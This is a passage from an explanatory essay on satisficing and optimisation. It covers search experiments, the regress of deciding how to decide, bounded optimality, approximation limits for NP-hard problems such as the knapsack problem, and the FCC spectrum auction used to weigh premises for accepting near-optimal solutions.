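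So far this is good evidence for Simon's description, but an optimiser would use a threshold too. An optimiser should set a lower threshold when the sums are harder, because examining each option costs more, and the students did this. But an optimiser's threshold should not depend on the length of the list, and the students' thresholds rose with length. In the first experiment, which used short sums, the estimated thresholds were $10.05 for 10 options, $11.73 for 20 and $16.38 for 40. By the equation for r, these thresholds would be optimal if examining one option cost about 32 cents on the shortest list, 21 cents on the middle one and 6 cents on the longest. The sums were equally hard on all three lists, so no single cost of search can explain the students' behaviour.

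In the second experiment the threshold should also have fallen over time, because a later improvement was less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. They suggest that the students may have followed a rule of thumb from everyday life, where a longer list may deserve more search because the chooser learns what is available. Such a rule is closer to Simon's account than to Stigler's, though the evidence comes from students at one university, and the estimates assume that everyone facing the same kind of list had the same threshold.

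No other team seems to have published a direct replication, and related work gives a mixed picture. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure, and found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, tested a rule that also falls between the two, in which people weigh the costs and gains of each search step as if it were their last. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, proposed taking the test out of the laboratory. A satisficer who has not looked at everything should choose the last item viewed, but so should an optimiser with a fixed threshold, so this test alone could not separate the two.

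### Deciding how long to decide

The students knew the distribution and could in principle have solved the equation for r, but the equation does not include the effort of solving it.

Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, sets the difficulty out in steps. Call the original problem P: choose X to make a payoff Π(X) as large as possible. Now suppose that thinking is costly. Someone who spends effort T, at a cost of C per unit, reaches a decision X(T) that tends to get closer to the best one as T grows. The new problem, F(P), is to choose T so as to maximise

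E{Π[X(T)]} − C·T,

the expected payoff minus the cost of thinking. If thinking is free, the answer is to think until the decision is perfect. If it is very expensive, the answer is to use a rule of thumb and not think at all. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called the balance between the two an "optimally imperfect decision". But F(P) is often harder than P, and there is no reason to expect someone who cannot solve P to solve it. Adding the cost of solving F(P) creates a third problem, F²(P), and so on without end. The statistician Leonard Savage considered treating calculation as an act to decide on, and suspected that it would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

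Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, found a related paradox in programs that search for a route through a very large network. If computing time counts as part of a solution's quality, the best solution is a good route that the program finds without examining any place off it. But to prove that no better route exists, the program has to examine other places, and the time this takes makes its solution worse than the ideal one.

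People do stop somewhere, and the philosophical problem, according to Lin in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, is to explain what would make it rational to stop. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, let the regress continue past every finite level and proved that it then produces a model of everything the agent could do, including every way of refining the agent's own perceptions. In that model the agent must choose the option that seems best. This gives economists a consistent way to describe a limited chooser as an optimiser, but "seems best" is a weak standard, since it is also met by the buyer who gives up after two quotes of $3 in a market where half the shops charge $2. Conlisk, more pragmatically, recommends that economists look at P and F(P) and, at least to begin with, ignore the rest. He thinks people might learn the right amount of thinking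 by repetition, but only under delicate conditions, including that the right amount stays the same from one problem to the next.

Because of the regress, no chooser can optimise at every level. Simon was right that at some level every chooser relies on a rule without having established that it is the best one. An outsider with full knowledge can still calculate the ideal stopping point and score a person's rule against it, as in the calculation with the students' thresholds.

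### Optimising the procedure instead of the choice

One way around the regress is to let somebody else do the optimising beforehand. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, 1995) takes this approach to artificial agents. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. The agent doesn't have to choose well by any absolute standard. It also doesn't have to deliberate about how long to deliberate, because its program already settles that.

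Their example is an automated mail sorter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quick reading routine takes 2 seconds and gets 70% of letters right, while a careful one takes 5 seconds and gets 95% right. Half the letters have to leave the belt after 4 seconds and the other half after 8. A program that runs only the careful routine sorts 47.5% of letters correctly, because it doesn't finish the urgent half in time. The quick routine alone gets 70%. A program that runs the quick routine first and then the careful one gets 82.5%, because it uses the quick answer for urgent letters and the careful answer for the rest. On a machine half as fast, the careful routine never finishes, and the quick routine alone does as well as any program.

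The best of these programs resembles an anytime algorithm, which has an answer early and improves it for as long as it runs. Branch-and-bound solvers behave this way once they find a feasible solution. If the operator knows how fast the answers usually improve, Stigler's rule applies directly, and the program should stop when the expected gain from another second is worth less than that second.

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people and call it resource rationality. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths assume that the mind makes the best use of its limited time and computing power, and work out which shortcuts it should use. Edward Vul and colleagues, in *One and Done?* (2014), argued that someone who decides by imagining possible outcomes should often imagine only a few, or even one. In the prediction task from Simon's essay, where one symbol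 appears 70% of the time, a person who imagines one symbol at random and predicts it is right 58% of the time. Imagining three and going with the majority raises this to 61%, and five to 63%. If imagining each symbol takes effort equivalent to losing two percentage points of accuracy, it is best to imagine one.

But the better strategy, always predicting the common symbol, takes no more effort than this, so the cost of thinking doesn't explain why almost nobody used it. A researcher who can pick the cost after seeing the behaviour can make nearly anything look optimal. Conlisk makes the same complaint about utility theory in general: "Where the empirical arrow falls, there we paint the utility bullseye."

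Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, remove some of this freedom by deriving the form of the cost from a few axioms. Their chooser starts with a probability p₀(x) of taking each option x and can shift towards better options, at a cost proportional to the information the shift takes. The best trade-off between value and cost gives each option a probability proportional to p₀(x)·e^(βU(x)), where U(x) is the option's value and β measures the chooser's resources. When β is zero, the starting probabilities don't change, and as β grows, the choice approaches the optimum. If the clinic from the first section were initially equally likely to choose either of its two best groups, with totals of 99 and 98, then with a β of 1 it would choose the better group 73% of the time. If the totals were 99 and 89, it would almost always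 choose the better group.

Like Simon's procedural rationality, these theories judge a procedure by what a particular machine or mind can do. But they require the best procedure rather than a good-enough one, and finding it may be much harder than any of the choices it will make. Russell and Subramanian encountered this difficulty and also defined a weaker property. It requires only that the program, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, do at least as well as the best program on the original machine, once the problems are large enough. This good-enough standard is a form of satisficing applied to programs rather than to the choices they make.

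### When the better option costs nothing

In every case so far, the better option was one the chooser had not found or could not see clearly, except for Simon's house seller, who receives two satisfactory offers, of $16,000 and $25,000, on the same day. Stigler's searcher would take the $25,000, since no further search is needed. Simon's model gives the same answer, as does a bounded-optimal program with time to compare two numbers. In Ortega and Braun's model, with values in thousands of dollars and a β of 1, the seller mistakenly takes the lower offer about once in 8,100 times. People in experiments also tend to take the best option they have seen. Reutskaja and colleagues found their subjects quite adept at this, and when the students in the experiment with sums switched options, they nearly always switched to a better one.

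The philosopher Michael Slote argued in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984) and *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that a person can rationally turn down something better, even when it is free, because what they have is good enough. One of his examples is an office worker who would enjoy a mid-afternoon snack from the free refrigerator beside the desk. The worker is neither dieting nor too busy, but leaves the snack alone out of contentment. Slote sees nothing irrational in this, and he thinks a house seller can be moderate in the same way.

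Philip Pettit replied to Slote in the same symposium in 1984. The seller can give a reason for accepting $16,000, which is that it is enough. But $25,000 is also enough, so this reason does not favour the lower offer, and the extra $9,000 favours the higher one. Slote's defenders can answer that a choice needs only sufficient reason behind it, and that a stronger reason for an alternative makes it attractive but not compulsory. The dispute is about whether that is so, and examples do not settle it easily because they tend to bring in other values. If the office worker enjoys being undisturbed or takes some pride in restraint, leaving the snack may be the best option. Michael Byron similarly argued in *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998) that either the satisficer has some further reason for taking less, which makes the choice a form of optimising, or the choice is irrational.

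David Schmidtz, in *Rational Choice and Moral Agency* (1995), argued that the further reason comes from the chooser's other goals. People have many aims and limited time, so it makes sense to settle for a good enough house and get on with the rest of life. This explains why a buyer stops looking, but it gives a seller with both offers in hand no reason to take the lower one unless it serves some other goal. A seller who wants the house to go to a young family has such a goal, but then price was not that seller's only objective.

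Byron's collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004) brought the two sides together, and James Dreier's chapter in it separates two questions that Slote had treated alike. Dreier thinks satisficing makes sense in ethics, because people also have interests of their own, and morality can allow them to do less than the morally best thing. He thinks it makes no sense for rationality as a whole, because all of a person's reasons, including those interests, already count in deciding which option is best, so none is left to justify choosing a worse one.

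Ben Bradley rejected the moral version too, in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). This version holds that an act is right if its results are good enough, and Bradley objects that every form of it lets people prevent a better outcome for no reason. Suppose the clinic has already booked A and B, for a total benefit of 99, and regards anything above 95 as satisfactory. The theory would permit a scheduler to cancel both appointments and book C and D, for a total of 98, although this lowers the total and saves nobody any trouble. Some satisficers reply that people may fall short of the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice from them, but Bradley argues that this restriction doesn't save the theory. His objection does not apply to a clinic whose program found C and D first and stopped before it came to A and B, because that clinic never had the better schedule to give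 up.

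## Whether a good enough solution is easier to compute than the best

A program that accepts C and D because their total of 98 meets the clinic's standard can skip the groups it has not yet reached. For NP-hard problems, however, finding a good enough solution is often no easier than finding the best one. How much a standard helps depends largely on how close it is to the optimum.

### From a standard to the optimum in eight questions

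Suppose a fast method could determine, for any clinic, whether some group fits into the available hours and has a total benefit of at least k. Deciding this is the satisficing problem with an aspiration level of k. The benefits of A, B, C and D sum to 197, so the best total is one of the 198 whole numbers from 0 to 197. Testing a k in the middle of the remaining range halves the number of possible totals.

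| Is there a group worth at least | Answer | Best total must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | yes | 99 and 197 |
| 148 | no | 99 and 147 |
| 123 | no | 99 and 122 |
| 111 | no | 99 and 110 |
| 105 | no | 99 and 104 |
| 102 | no | 99 and 101 |
| 100 | no | 99 and 99 |

Seven questions are enough here, and eight are enough whatever the answers are, because eight halvings can separate up to 256 numbers. Four more questions identify the group. The others can't reach 99 without A or without B, so both belong in the group. They can reach it without C, so the clinic drops C, and then drops D for the same reason.

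A program can find the highest total benefit in a knapsack problem by asking whether any selection reaches a given total and halving the range of possible totals after each answer. The number of questions grows only with the number of digits in the benefits, and 40 are enough for whole-number benefits that sum to a trillion. A fast method for the satisficing question would therefore give a fast method for finding the optimum, which does not exist for the knapsack problem unless P equals NP.

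The argument is about a method that works for every clinic and every standard k, but many values of k are easy. With the tie broken towards C, the greedy rule finds a total of 89, and allowing fractions of a treatment shows that no group can exceed 100. The clinic can therefore meet any standard up to 89 and rule out any above 100 without searching. Only standards between those totals need a search, and an operator who sets a standard in advance doesn't know whether it will fall in that range.

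### Lowering the standard until something passes

Simon's chooser lowers the aspiration level when it finds nothing satisfactory. Suppose the clinic starts with a level of 100, lowers it after each failure, and examines B alone, D alone, B and D, and B and C, in that order. If it lowers the level by 5 each time, it rejects the first three and accepts B and C, with a total of 89. If it lowers the level by 20, it accepts B and D, with 87. If it lowers the level by 60, it accepts D alone, with 48, and leaves half its hours unused.

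A system that keeps lowering its standard until an option meets it will always choose something. Its choice depends on how quickly it lowers the standard and the order in which it searches, and there is no limit on how much worse that choice may be than the best one.

If the clinic lowers its standard by 10% at a time, and only after proving that no group meets the current one, the group it accepts is guaranteed to be within 10% of the optimum. But each proof has to rule out every group, and lowering the standard is otherwise quick because it skips these proofs.

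### How close a fast method can get

An approximation algorithm avoids this choice because it guarantees a share of the optimum, such as 90%. The largest share that can be guaranteed varies enormously between problems. In the table, n is the number of people.

| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee | What no fast method can guarantee unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | any chosen percentage below 100% of the optimum | 100% |
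| Satisfying members' wishes (maximum 3-satisfiability) | 87.5% of members | any fixed higher percentage |
| Guarding corridors (minimum vertex cover) | at most twice the minimum number of guards | any fixed factor below 2 |
| Largest group without conflicts (maximum independent set) | slightly more than a 1/n share of the optimum | a 1/n^0.99 share |

The knapsack problem allows any accuracy short of perfection. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim showed this in 1975 with a method that rounds the benefits and then solves the rounded problem exactly. It uses a different table from the one in the first section. For each possible total benefit t, the table records the fewest hours that can produce it. If applicant i needs wᵢ hours and gains bᵢ, the fewest hours for a total of t using the first i applicants are

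hᵢ(t) = min{hᵢ₋₁(t), wᵢ + hᵢ₋₁(t − bᵢ)}.

The first term leaves applicant i out and the second includes them. When the table is full, the program picks the highest total that needs no more than the available hours. This is exact, but it needs a column for every possible total, which is impractical when the benefits are large numbers. With n applicants and a tolerance of ε, the rounding method proceeds as follows:

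1. Remove anyone who needs more than the available hours, and let P be the largest benefit among the rest.
2. Set a unit K = εP/n.
3. Divide each benefit by K and drop the fraction.
4. Fill in the table with these smaller numbers, and treat the group it finds.

Rounding lowers each applicant's benefit by less than K, so it lowers any group's total by less than nK, which equals εP. The chosen group's rounded total is at least as high as that of the truly optimal group, so its true total falls short of the optimum by less than εP. The clinic could treat only the applicant with benefit P, so the optimum is at least P, and the shortfall is less than ε times the optimum.

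With 100 applicants and a largest benefit of one billion, the exact table could need 10 trillion cells. A tolerance of 1% sets the unit at 100,000 and shrinks the table to at most 100 million cells, which an ordinary computer can fill in seconds.

With a unit of 10, the benefits in the four-applicant example become 6, 3, 5 and 4. A and B total 9, and so do C and D, so the program may return either pair. Choosing C and D instead of A and B would reduce the total benefit by 1, although the proof allows for a loss of almost 40. It would also mean treating two different people.

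The guarantee has to be a percentage. If a fast method always came within 10 units of the optimum, multiplying every benefit by 11 beforehand would make different totals differ by at least 11, so any group within 10 units of the best would be the best. Extra constraints also weaken the guarantee. If nurses and rooms are both scarce, fast methods still exist for any chosen percentage, but their running time has 1/ε in the exponent, where ε is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1%, they are fast in theory but not in practice, and some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable unless P equals NP.

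### Problems where the guarantee stops short

For other problems, there is a limit to how good the guarantee can be. Suppose a community centre has 50 yes-or-no decisions to make and 800 members. Each member names a preferred answer to three of the decisions and is content if at least one of the three goes their way. If the centre tosses a coin for each decision, all three go against a given member one time in eight, so on average 700 members are content. The centre can guarantee at least 700 by making the decisions one at a time, each time choosing the answer that leaves the expected number of content members higher if the remaining decisions were made by coin toss.

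Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no fast method for this problem can guarantee satisfying more than 87.5% of people on every input, even when some set of decisions would satisfy everyone. A standard of 87.5% can always be met quickly, while a standard of 88% can be intractable. A similar limit of about 63% applies to the greedy rule for choosing a varied list of items.

For some minimisation problems, a simple method can also guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the minimum. Suppose a museum wants a guard at at least one end of every corridor, using as few guards as possible. It can pick any unguarded corridor, place guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is guarded. The corridors it picks share no ends, so even the best plan needs at least one guard for each of them. The museum places two for each, so it uses at most twice the minimum.

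For a long time nobody could show that a factor of 2 was the limit. Subhash Khot and Oded Regev showed that it would be if the Unique Games Conjecture were true. This conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002, says that for certain puzzles it is NP-hard to distinguish those where nearly all the conditions can hold together from those where hardly any can. Without the conjecture, the best limit was about 1.41. An AI proof settled the conjecture in 2026, so the factor of 2 now depends only on P ≠ NP. The proof surprised Gasarch, who that January had still expected to wait 10 to 20 years (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026).

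The last row of the table shows how weak a guarantee can be. Suppose the clinic has plenty of hours, but certain pairs of applicants must not attend together, and it wants to treat the largest group without such a pair. This is the same problem as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends, with conflicts in place of missing friendships. Treating one of the n applicants guarantees 1/n of the optimum. David Zuckerman proved that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee 1/n^(1−ε) of the optimum for any fixed ε above zero.

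The theorem covers large inputs without giving a minimum size. If it held for a million applicants with ε = 0.1, a fast method might find a group of four where a group of 250,000 exists.

Structure in the input can make an approximate solution easy to compute. If no applicant conflicts with more than three others, the clinic can accept any applicant, remove those who conflict with them, and repeat until no one is left. Each acceptance removes at most four people from the pool, so the clinic accepts at least a quarter of all applicants, and therefore at least a quarter of the largest possible number.

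The best result that a fast method can guarantee may be no better than what a chooser would get by doing no work. In Liu's example of the investor, no fast deterministic method could guarantee more after every possible report than ignoring the report would. Liu also considers the weaker demand of doing well on average over the reports. If good and bad companies are equally common, always buying yields 6 on average (10 from a good company, 2 from a bad one), and perfect knowledge yields 7.5 (10 or 5). Always buying therefore secures 80% of the best average payoff. Under a standard complexity assumption, no fast method can guarantee a higher share for every way of producing reports. This limit does not apply if only a limited number of different reports can occur, because the investor can then simulate the process many times and, with high probability, come as close to the best average as desired.

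### The state of P versus NP

None of the limits in the table would hold if P equalled NP. Whether it does is still an open question, but on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Researchers have regarded this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Basu and Sabin quote a later post in which Aaronson says he feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

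Three known barriers rule out whole families of proof techniques for the main question. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which AI agents test each new approach against these barriers. After a day, the project's checked results were small lemmas and formal versions of known facts.

Basu and Sabin point out that a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily help a clinic. "Fast" in this theory includes running times such as n^100, which would be useless for even ten applicants.

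### A game in which the threshold is cheaper

Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) prove in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* that satisficing can take less computation than finding the best solution in one kind of game. Two players move a token around a network of positions forever. Each move has a whole-number cost, and one player wants the total to be low while the other wants it to be high. Later costs count for less, because each cost is divided by a discount factor d once for every earlier move. If d is 2 and the costs are 1, 3 and 2, followed by zeros, the total is 1 + 3/2 + 2/4 = 3. Such games can represent a machine that must stay within its battery life whatever its surroundings do.

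Value iteration, the standard optimising method, computes the best total each player can secure over one move, then over two, and so on. Bansal and colleagues show that in the worst case the number of rounds must grow in proportion to the number of positions, and each round examines every move. If the question is only whether the total can stay below a threshold, the method can stop early when the threshold is far from the optimum, but it needs as many rounds as before when the threshold is close. As with the clinic, the standards that are hard to check are those near the best value, which nobody knows beforehand.

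Their own method in effect tracks the remaining budget instead of estimating the total. Suppose that the threshold is 3, d is 2, and every move costs between 0 and 5. A move that costs 1 leaves the player with 2, and because later costs count half as much, this is equivalent to a budget of 4 at the next step. A move that costs 3 then leaves 1, which is equivalent to 2 at the step after that, and a move that costs 2 leaves nothing.

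A budget of 10 or more can never run out, since losing 5 at every step adds up to only 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10. A budget below zero can never recover. That leaves ten budgets to track, from 0 to 9. The method combines each position with each budget, then checks whether the player can always avoid running out. This takes time proportional to the size of the combined network.

Bansal and colleagues tested the methods on about 290 games with from 3 to more than 50,000 positions. Value iteration solved no game with 200 positions or more, while the budget method solved much larger ones. The budget method's running time stayed steady as they changed the threshold, while value iteration with early stopping slowed sharply near the optimum.

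The speedup requires the discount factor to be a whole number, because otherwise the budget can take infinitely many fractional values. The list of budgets grows in proportion to the largest cost, whereas the time for value iteration grows only with the number of digits in that cost. The proof compares the new method only with value iteration, so it does not rule out a better optimising method.

The result is also compatible with the halving argument, because the exact optimum can be a fraction with a very long denominator. Finding it by halving may then take a number of questions proportional to the number of positions, which cancels the saving. Neither problem is NP-hard when d is a whole number, so the gain is only a speedup over a method that is already fast.

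The player can also combine a threshold with further requirements, such as returning to a charging point again and again, and the same kind of method still works. An optimal strategy may conflict with these requirements. Simon's separate minimum for each component also allows such additions.

### What a heuristic computes

Many programs for hard problems rely on heuristics. According to *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010), a heuristic always computes some function exactly, but a different one from the function it is supposed to compute. Let f be the function that assigns each clinic its best group, and f_H the function that assigns the group found by the greedy rule. With the tie broken towards C, f gives A and B, while f_H gives B and C. A clinic that announces f but runs the greedy rule is applying a rule it never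 announced, and A, who is left out as a result, may object.

Psychologists often model a mental ability as an NP-hard function and then suggest that the mind uses heuristics to compute it. One example is the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory that people accept or reject beliefs so as to satisfy as many links between them as possible. If the function and the heuristic give different answers for some input, the theory makes two incompatible predictions about what a person will do, so evidence for one is evidence against the other.

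Unless P equals NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard function is wrong on infinitely many inputs, even if it gave the right answer in every test. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table, consult the table first and run the heuristic on everything else, and so have a fast exact method.

This is weaker than it sounds, since infinitely many errors can still be rare. Later work by Mitsunori Ogihara and Osamu Watanabe strengthens it a little for NP-hard yes-or-no problems. It implies that the number of errors among inputs of a given length cannot stay below a fixed power of that length. But the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, so even that many errors could be a vanishing share of them.

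Another defence is that the heuristic is right on all the inputs that matter. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the theorist should then say which inputs those are. If the heuristic is exact and fast on them, the function restricted to those inputs is tractable, and the theory should have been about that function from the start. The same reply applies to an operator whose clinics are all small enough for the exact table in the first section.

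The most important objection for allocation is that the heuristic's answer may be wrong but close. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham measure closeness by how many parts of the answer differ. Suppose a fast method always returned a group that differed from an optimal one in at most three applicants. With 100 applicants, only 166,751 groups are within three changes of any given group. A computer could check them all, discard those that need too many hours and keep the best, which would be the optimum. The same reasoning works for any fixed number of changes and for many other NP-hard problems, so no such method exists unless P equals NP.

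They conclude that only tractable functions can be approximated, which is too strong if closeness means total benefit, because the rounding method gets within 1% of the best total for an NP-hard problem. The proof fails there because far too many very different groups may have totals within 1% of the best to check them all. A fast method for the knapsack problem can therefore get as close as anyone likes to the best total without being guaranteed to choose nearly the same people. Choosing C and D, for example, gives a total about 1% below the optimum but includes no one from the optimal group.

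Combining several heuristics does not guarantee the best group either. If at least one of them found the best group for each clinic, running them all and keeping the highest total would be a fast exact method. So if no fast exact method exists, then for any finite set of fast heuristics there are clinics where none of them finds the best group.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues' *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (2014) distinguishes three meanings of approximation: a similar answer, an answer of similar value, or a high probability of the right answer. Many functions in psychology are hard to approximate in any of these senses. For instance, finding the most probable explanation of some evidence is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. The paper therefore argues that anyone who says a mind approximates an intractable function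 should show that this particular function can be approximated.

### Finding a rule that is good enough

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham recommend changing the function until it is tractable, but warn that replacing "best" with "good enough" may not achieve this. In the community centre's problem, with any number of preferences per member, finding decisions that leave at least λ members content is intractable when λ can be any number. Restricting the inputs can work better. If each member names at most two preferences, a fast method can determine whether everybody can be content. If not everybody can, finding the largest number of members who can be content is still NP-hard, but a fast method exists for small values of λ.

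A method can also succeed in ordinary conditions because its inputs are restricted. The analogy in the 2014 paper is a bird that flies well in normal weather but fails in an extreme storm, since its ability to fly depends on the range of conditions as well as on its wings.

Someone still has to find a rule that suits the usual conditions. Lieder and Griffiths, whose theory of resource rationality appeared in the previous section, suggest that evolution has largely found such rules for people. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine how hard it is to find one. They start from a list of situations, a set of possible actions and a score between 0 and 1 for each action in each situation. The task is to find a decision procedure of a permitted kind whose average score reaches a set minimum. This is satisficing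 applied to procedures, and the minimum can be well below 1.

They prove that the task is NP-hard for three kinds of procedure that are themselves fast to run: collections of simple heuristics, collections of specialised modules, and resource-rational heuristics. Finding a classically rational procedure is easier, because a short program can list every action and pick the best, although running it may take too long to be practical. An operator who wants a quick rule that does well enough on past cases can face the same kind of search when setting up the rule.

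Like the other results, this one is about the worst case. Rich and colleagues think people probably cope because the problems they face tend to be solvable, but they say this is not yet an explanation.

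## The case for accepting approximate solutions, premise by premise

Hardness results explain why a clinic may not know its best group of applicants. They do not show that it should treat the group it has found. An operator who stops a solver at C and D, with a total of 98, and calls the result good enough relies on an argument with at least five premises:

1. The operator cannot find the optimum in the time available.
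2. The exact alternative is to solve a simplified version of the problem, and its answer may be worse.
3. The objective is only an estimate, so a gap smaller than the error in the estimate does not matter.
4. People behave the same whichever algorithm the operator uses.
5. A small loss in the total is a small loss for each person.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why the operator has nothing better to use. Premises 3, 4 and 5 explain why using the near-optimal solution does little harm. Each premise can hold for one system and fail for another.

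### Premise 1: the optimum is out of reach

NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so it does not establish this premise. The clinic can find its optimum with a table in a fraction of a second, RECORD solves knapsack problems that researchers designed to be difficult, and kidney-exchange programmes match donors to patients exactly. An operator therefore has to show that its own inputs are too hard to solve in the time it has. The designers of a large US auction did this in unusual detail.

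In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to wireless companies. Stations that kept their rights had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. In the buying half of this "incentive auction", software offered each station a price for its rights and lowered it in steps. A station could leave the auction at any step and go on broadcasting. Before each cut, a program checked whether the station would still fit on the remaining channels alongside every station that had already left the auction. If not, its price froze, and the FCC bought its rights at that price.

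Each check is an NP-complete problem. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020) reports that the auction needed about 75,000 checks. The FCC wanted prices to fall at least twice in each eight-hour day, which left one minute for each check. *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) reports how many checks different programs solved within that minute in simulated auctions.

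| Program | Checks solved within a minute |
|---|---|
| Best commercial optimisation solver | under 40% |
| Best ready-made logic solver | about 80% |
| SATFC, built for the auction | over 96% |

SATFC runs eight solvers in parallel, which its designers chose by an automated search through a very large number of configurations. It also stores sets of stations that it has already found to fit. Every subset of such a set fits too, so the program can confirm that a new set fits by finding a stored one that contains it.

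These percentages cover only the harder checks, where the program could not simply add the new station to the existing arrangement. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) found that fewer than 3% of checks in the most crowded band were of this kind. SATFC solved 88% of the hard checks in under a second, and it solved 99.9% of all checks, including the easy ones. *Solving the Station Repacking Problem* (Fréchette, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2016) reported that SATFC solved 99.6% of an earlier set of hard problems from the FCC's simulations within a minute. So the exact answer was available in time for nearly all of these NP-complete problems.

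A high solving rate does not rule out a large loss. Newman and colleagues also simulated national auctions with a crude checker that only tried to add each station to the existing arrangement. It solved 98% of checks, but the auctions that used it cost 3.55 times as much as those with SATFC, a difference of about $5.1 billion. The checks it failed to solve came when the channels were nearly full and prices were still high.

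Each check tested only whether the stations would fit. Finding the most valuable set of stations to keep on the air was far harder. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could not solve that problem exactly for the whole country, even with weeks on powerful computer clusters. They could solve it for 218 stations around New York, where the auction's result was close to the optimum. The stations it took off the air were worth 4.8% more on average than those removed in the best solution. The exact calculation took more than 90 days of processor time on average, while a simulated auction took less than an hour and a half. Premise 1 was therefore false for almost all the checks, true for the national optimum, and true for the regional optimum only if nobody could wait three months or buy more processors.

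The premise also depends on how much work the operator has put into its solver. With only ready-made software, the FCC would have left a fifth of the hard checks unsolved. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues later estimated in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (2023) that the best ready-made solver would have raised the auction's average cost by 22% to 45%. Once the FCC had SATFC, giving the program more time on difficult checks, in either of two ways, changed costs and efficiency by only about 1%.

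Deadlines can be real. The first round had 1,030 bidding stations, so allowing an hour for each check could have stretched that round to more than 42 days. Hansson and Mayer describe a general who must choose between two colonels. One promises a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days, and the other a riskier plan in three hours. If both plans were ready, the general would take the brilliant one, but the general has to choose a planner, and the battle may start before the three days are up.

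Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen use a similar point to answer people who ask what happened to the missing 37% when a method guarantees 63% of the optimum. In the problems they study, the full optimum is "only a utopia in the analyst's mind", so the choice is between suboptimal methods with a good guarantee and those with none. This is a good answer for the national spectrum problem, but not for a clinic that could quickly find the optimum by filling in the table.

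### Premise 2: the exact alternative is a simplified model

An operator who cannot solve the real problem exactly can often solve a simpler version of it exactly. Simon counted this as satisficing, and he also counted finding a satisfactory answer to a more realistic model. He said in his Nobel lecture that neither approach was better in general.

His production rule for a factory shows how a simplification can let a planner leave out the probabilities of high and low sales. The factory faces uncertain orders and can either change its output every month, which is expensive, or keep output steady and hold stock. If costs are quadratic, the best output is a weighted sum of known quantities, and the only sales forecast the planner needs is the average.

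The effect is easy to see with invented figures for a single month. The factory made 100 units last month and has no stock, and this month's orders will be either 120 or 160, with equal probability. The simplified model charges the square of the change in output plus the square of the difference between output P and orders. The average cost is

(P − 100)² + (P − 140)² + 400,

where 140 is the average forecast and 400 comes from the uncertainty. The 400 is the same for every P, so the uncertainty has no influence on the choice. The best output is halfway between 100 and 140, which is 120.

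Suppose the real costs are $1 for each unit of change in output, $1 for each unsold unit, and either $5 or $2 for each unit the factory fails to supply. A planner who prefers the realistic model keeps these costs but tries only outputs of 100, 150 and 200 and chooses the cheapest, which is 150 at either shortage cost.

| Plan | Average cost if a missing unit costs $5 | Average cost if a missing unit costs $2 |
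|---|---|---|
| 120 units, the exact optimum of the simplified model | $120 | $60 |
| 150 units, the best found by the rough search | $90 | $75 |
| The true optimum | $80 (160 units) | $60 (120 units) |

When shortages are expensive, the rough search finds the better plan, because the quadratic model penalizes a missing unit and an unsold one equally. When shortages are cheap, the simplified model happens to find the true optimum. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about a particular model and a particular search, and an operator can test it by comparing the two plans on the realistic costs. This comparison is quick even when finding the best plan would take years.

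The FCC needed both approaches. Fully calculating the interference from one channel assignment took days of computer time, so the FCC replaced the calculation with a rule that no single station could interfere with more than 0.5% of another's existing audience. Several neighbours together could in principle far exceed that limit, but Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that in simulations the total never exceeded it by much. SATFC then looked for exact answers to the simplified problem, within an auction that did not try to find the optimum. The FCC tested its simplification against the full calculation, and an operator who relies on premise 2 should make the same kind of comparison in the other direction.

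### Premise 3: the gap is smaller than the error

The benefits in the clinic's table are predictions. Suppose the errors in the groups' predicted totals are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5. The error in the difference between two totals then has a standard deviation of about 7, which is much larger than the 1-point difference between the group of A and B (99) and the group of C and D (98). If the clinic knows nothing else about the groups, the chance that A and B are the better group is only about 56%.

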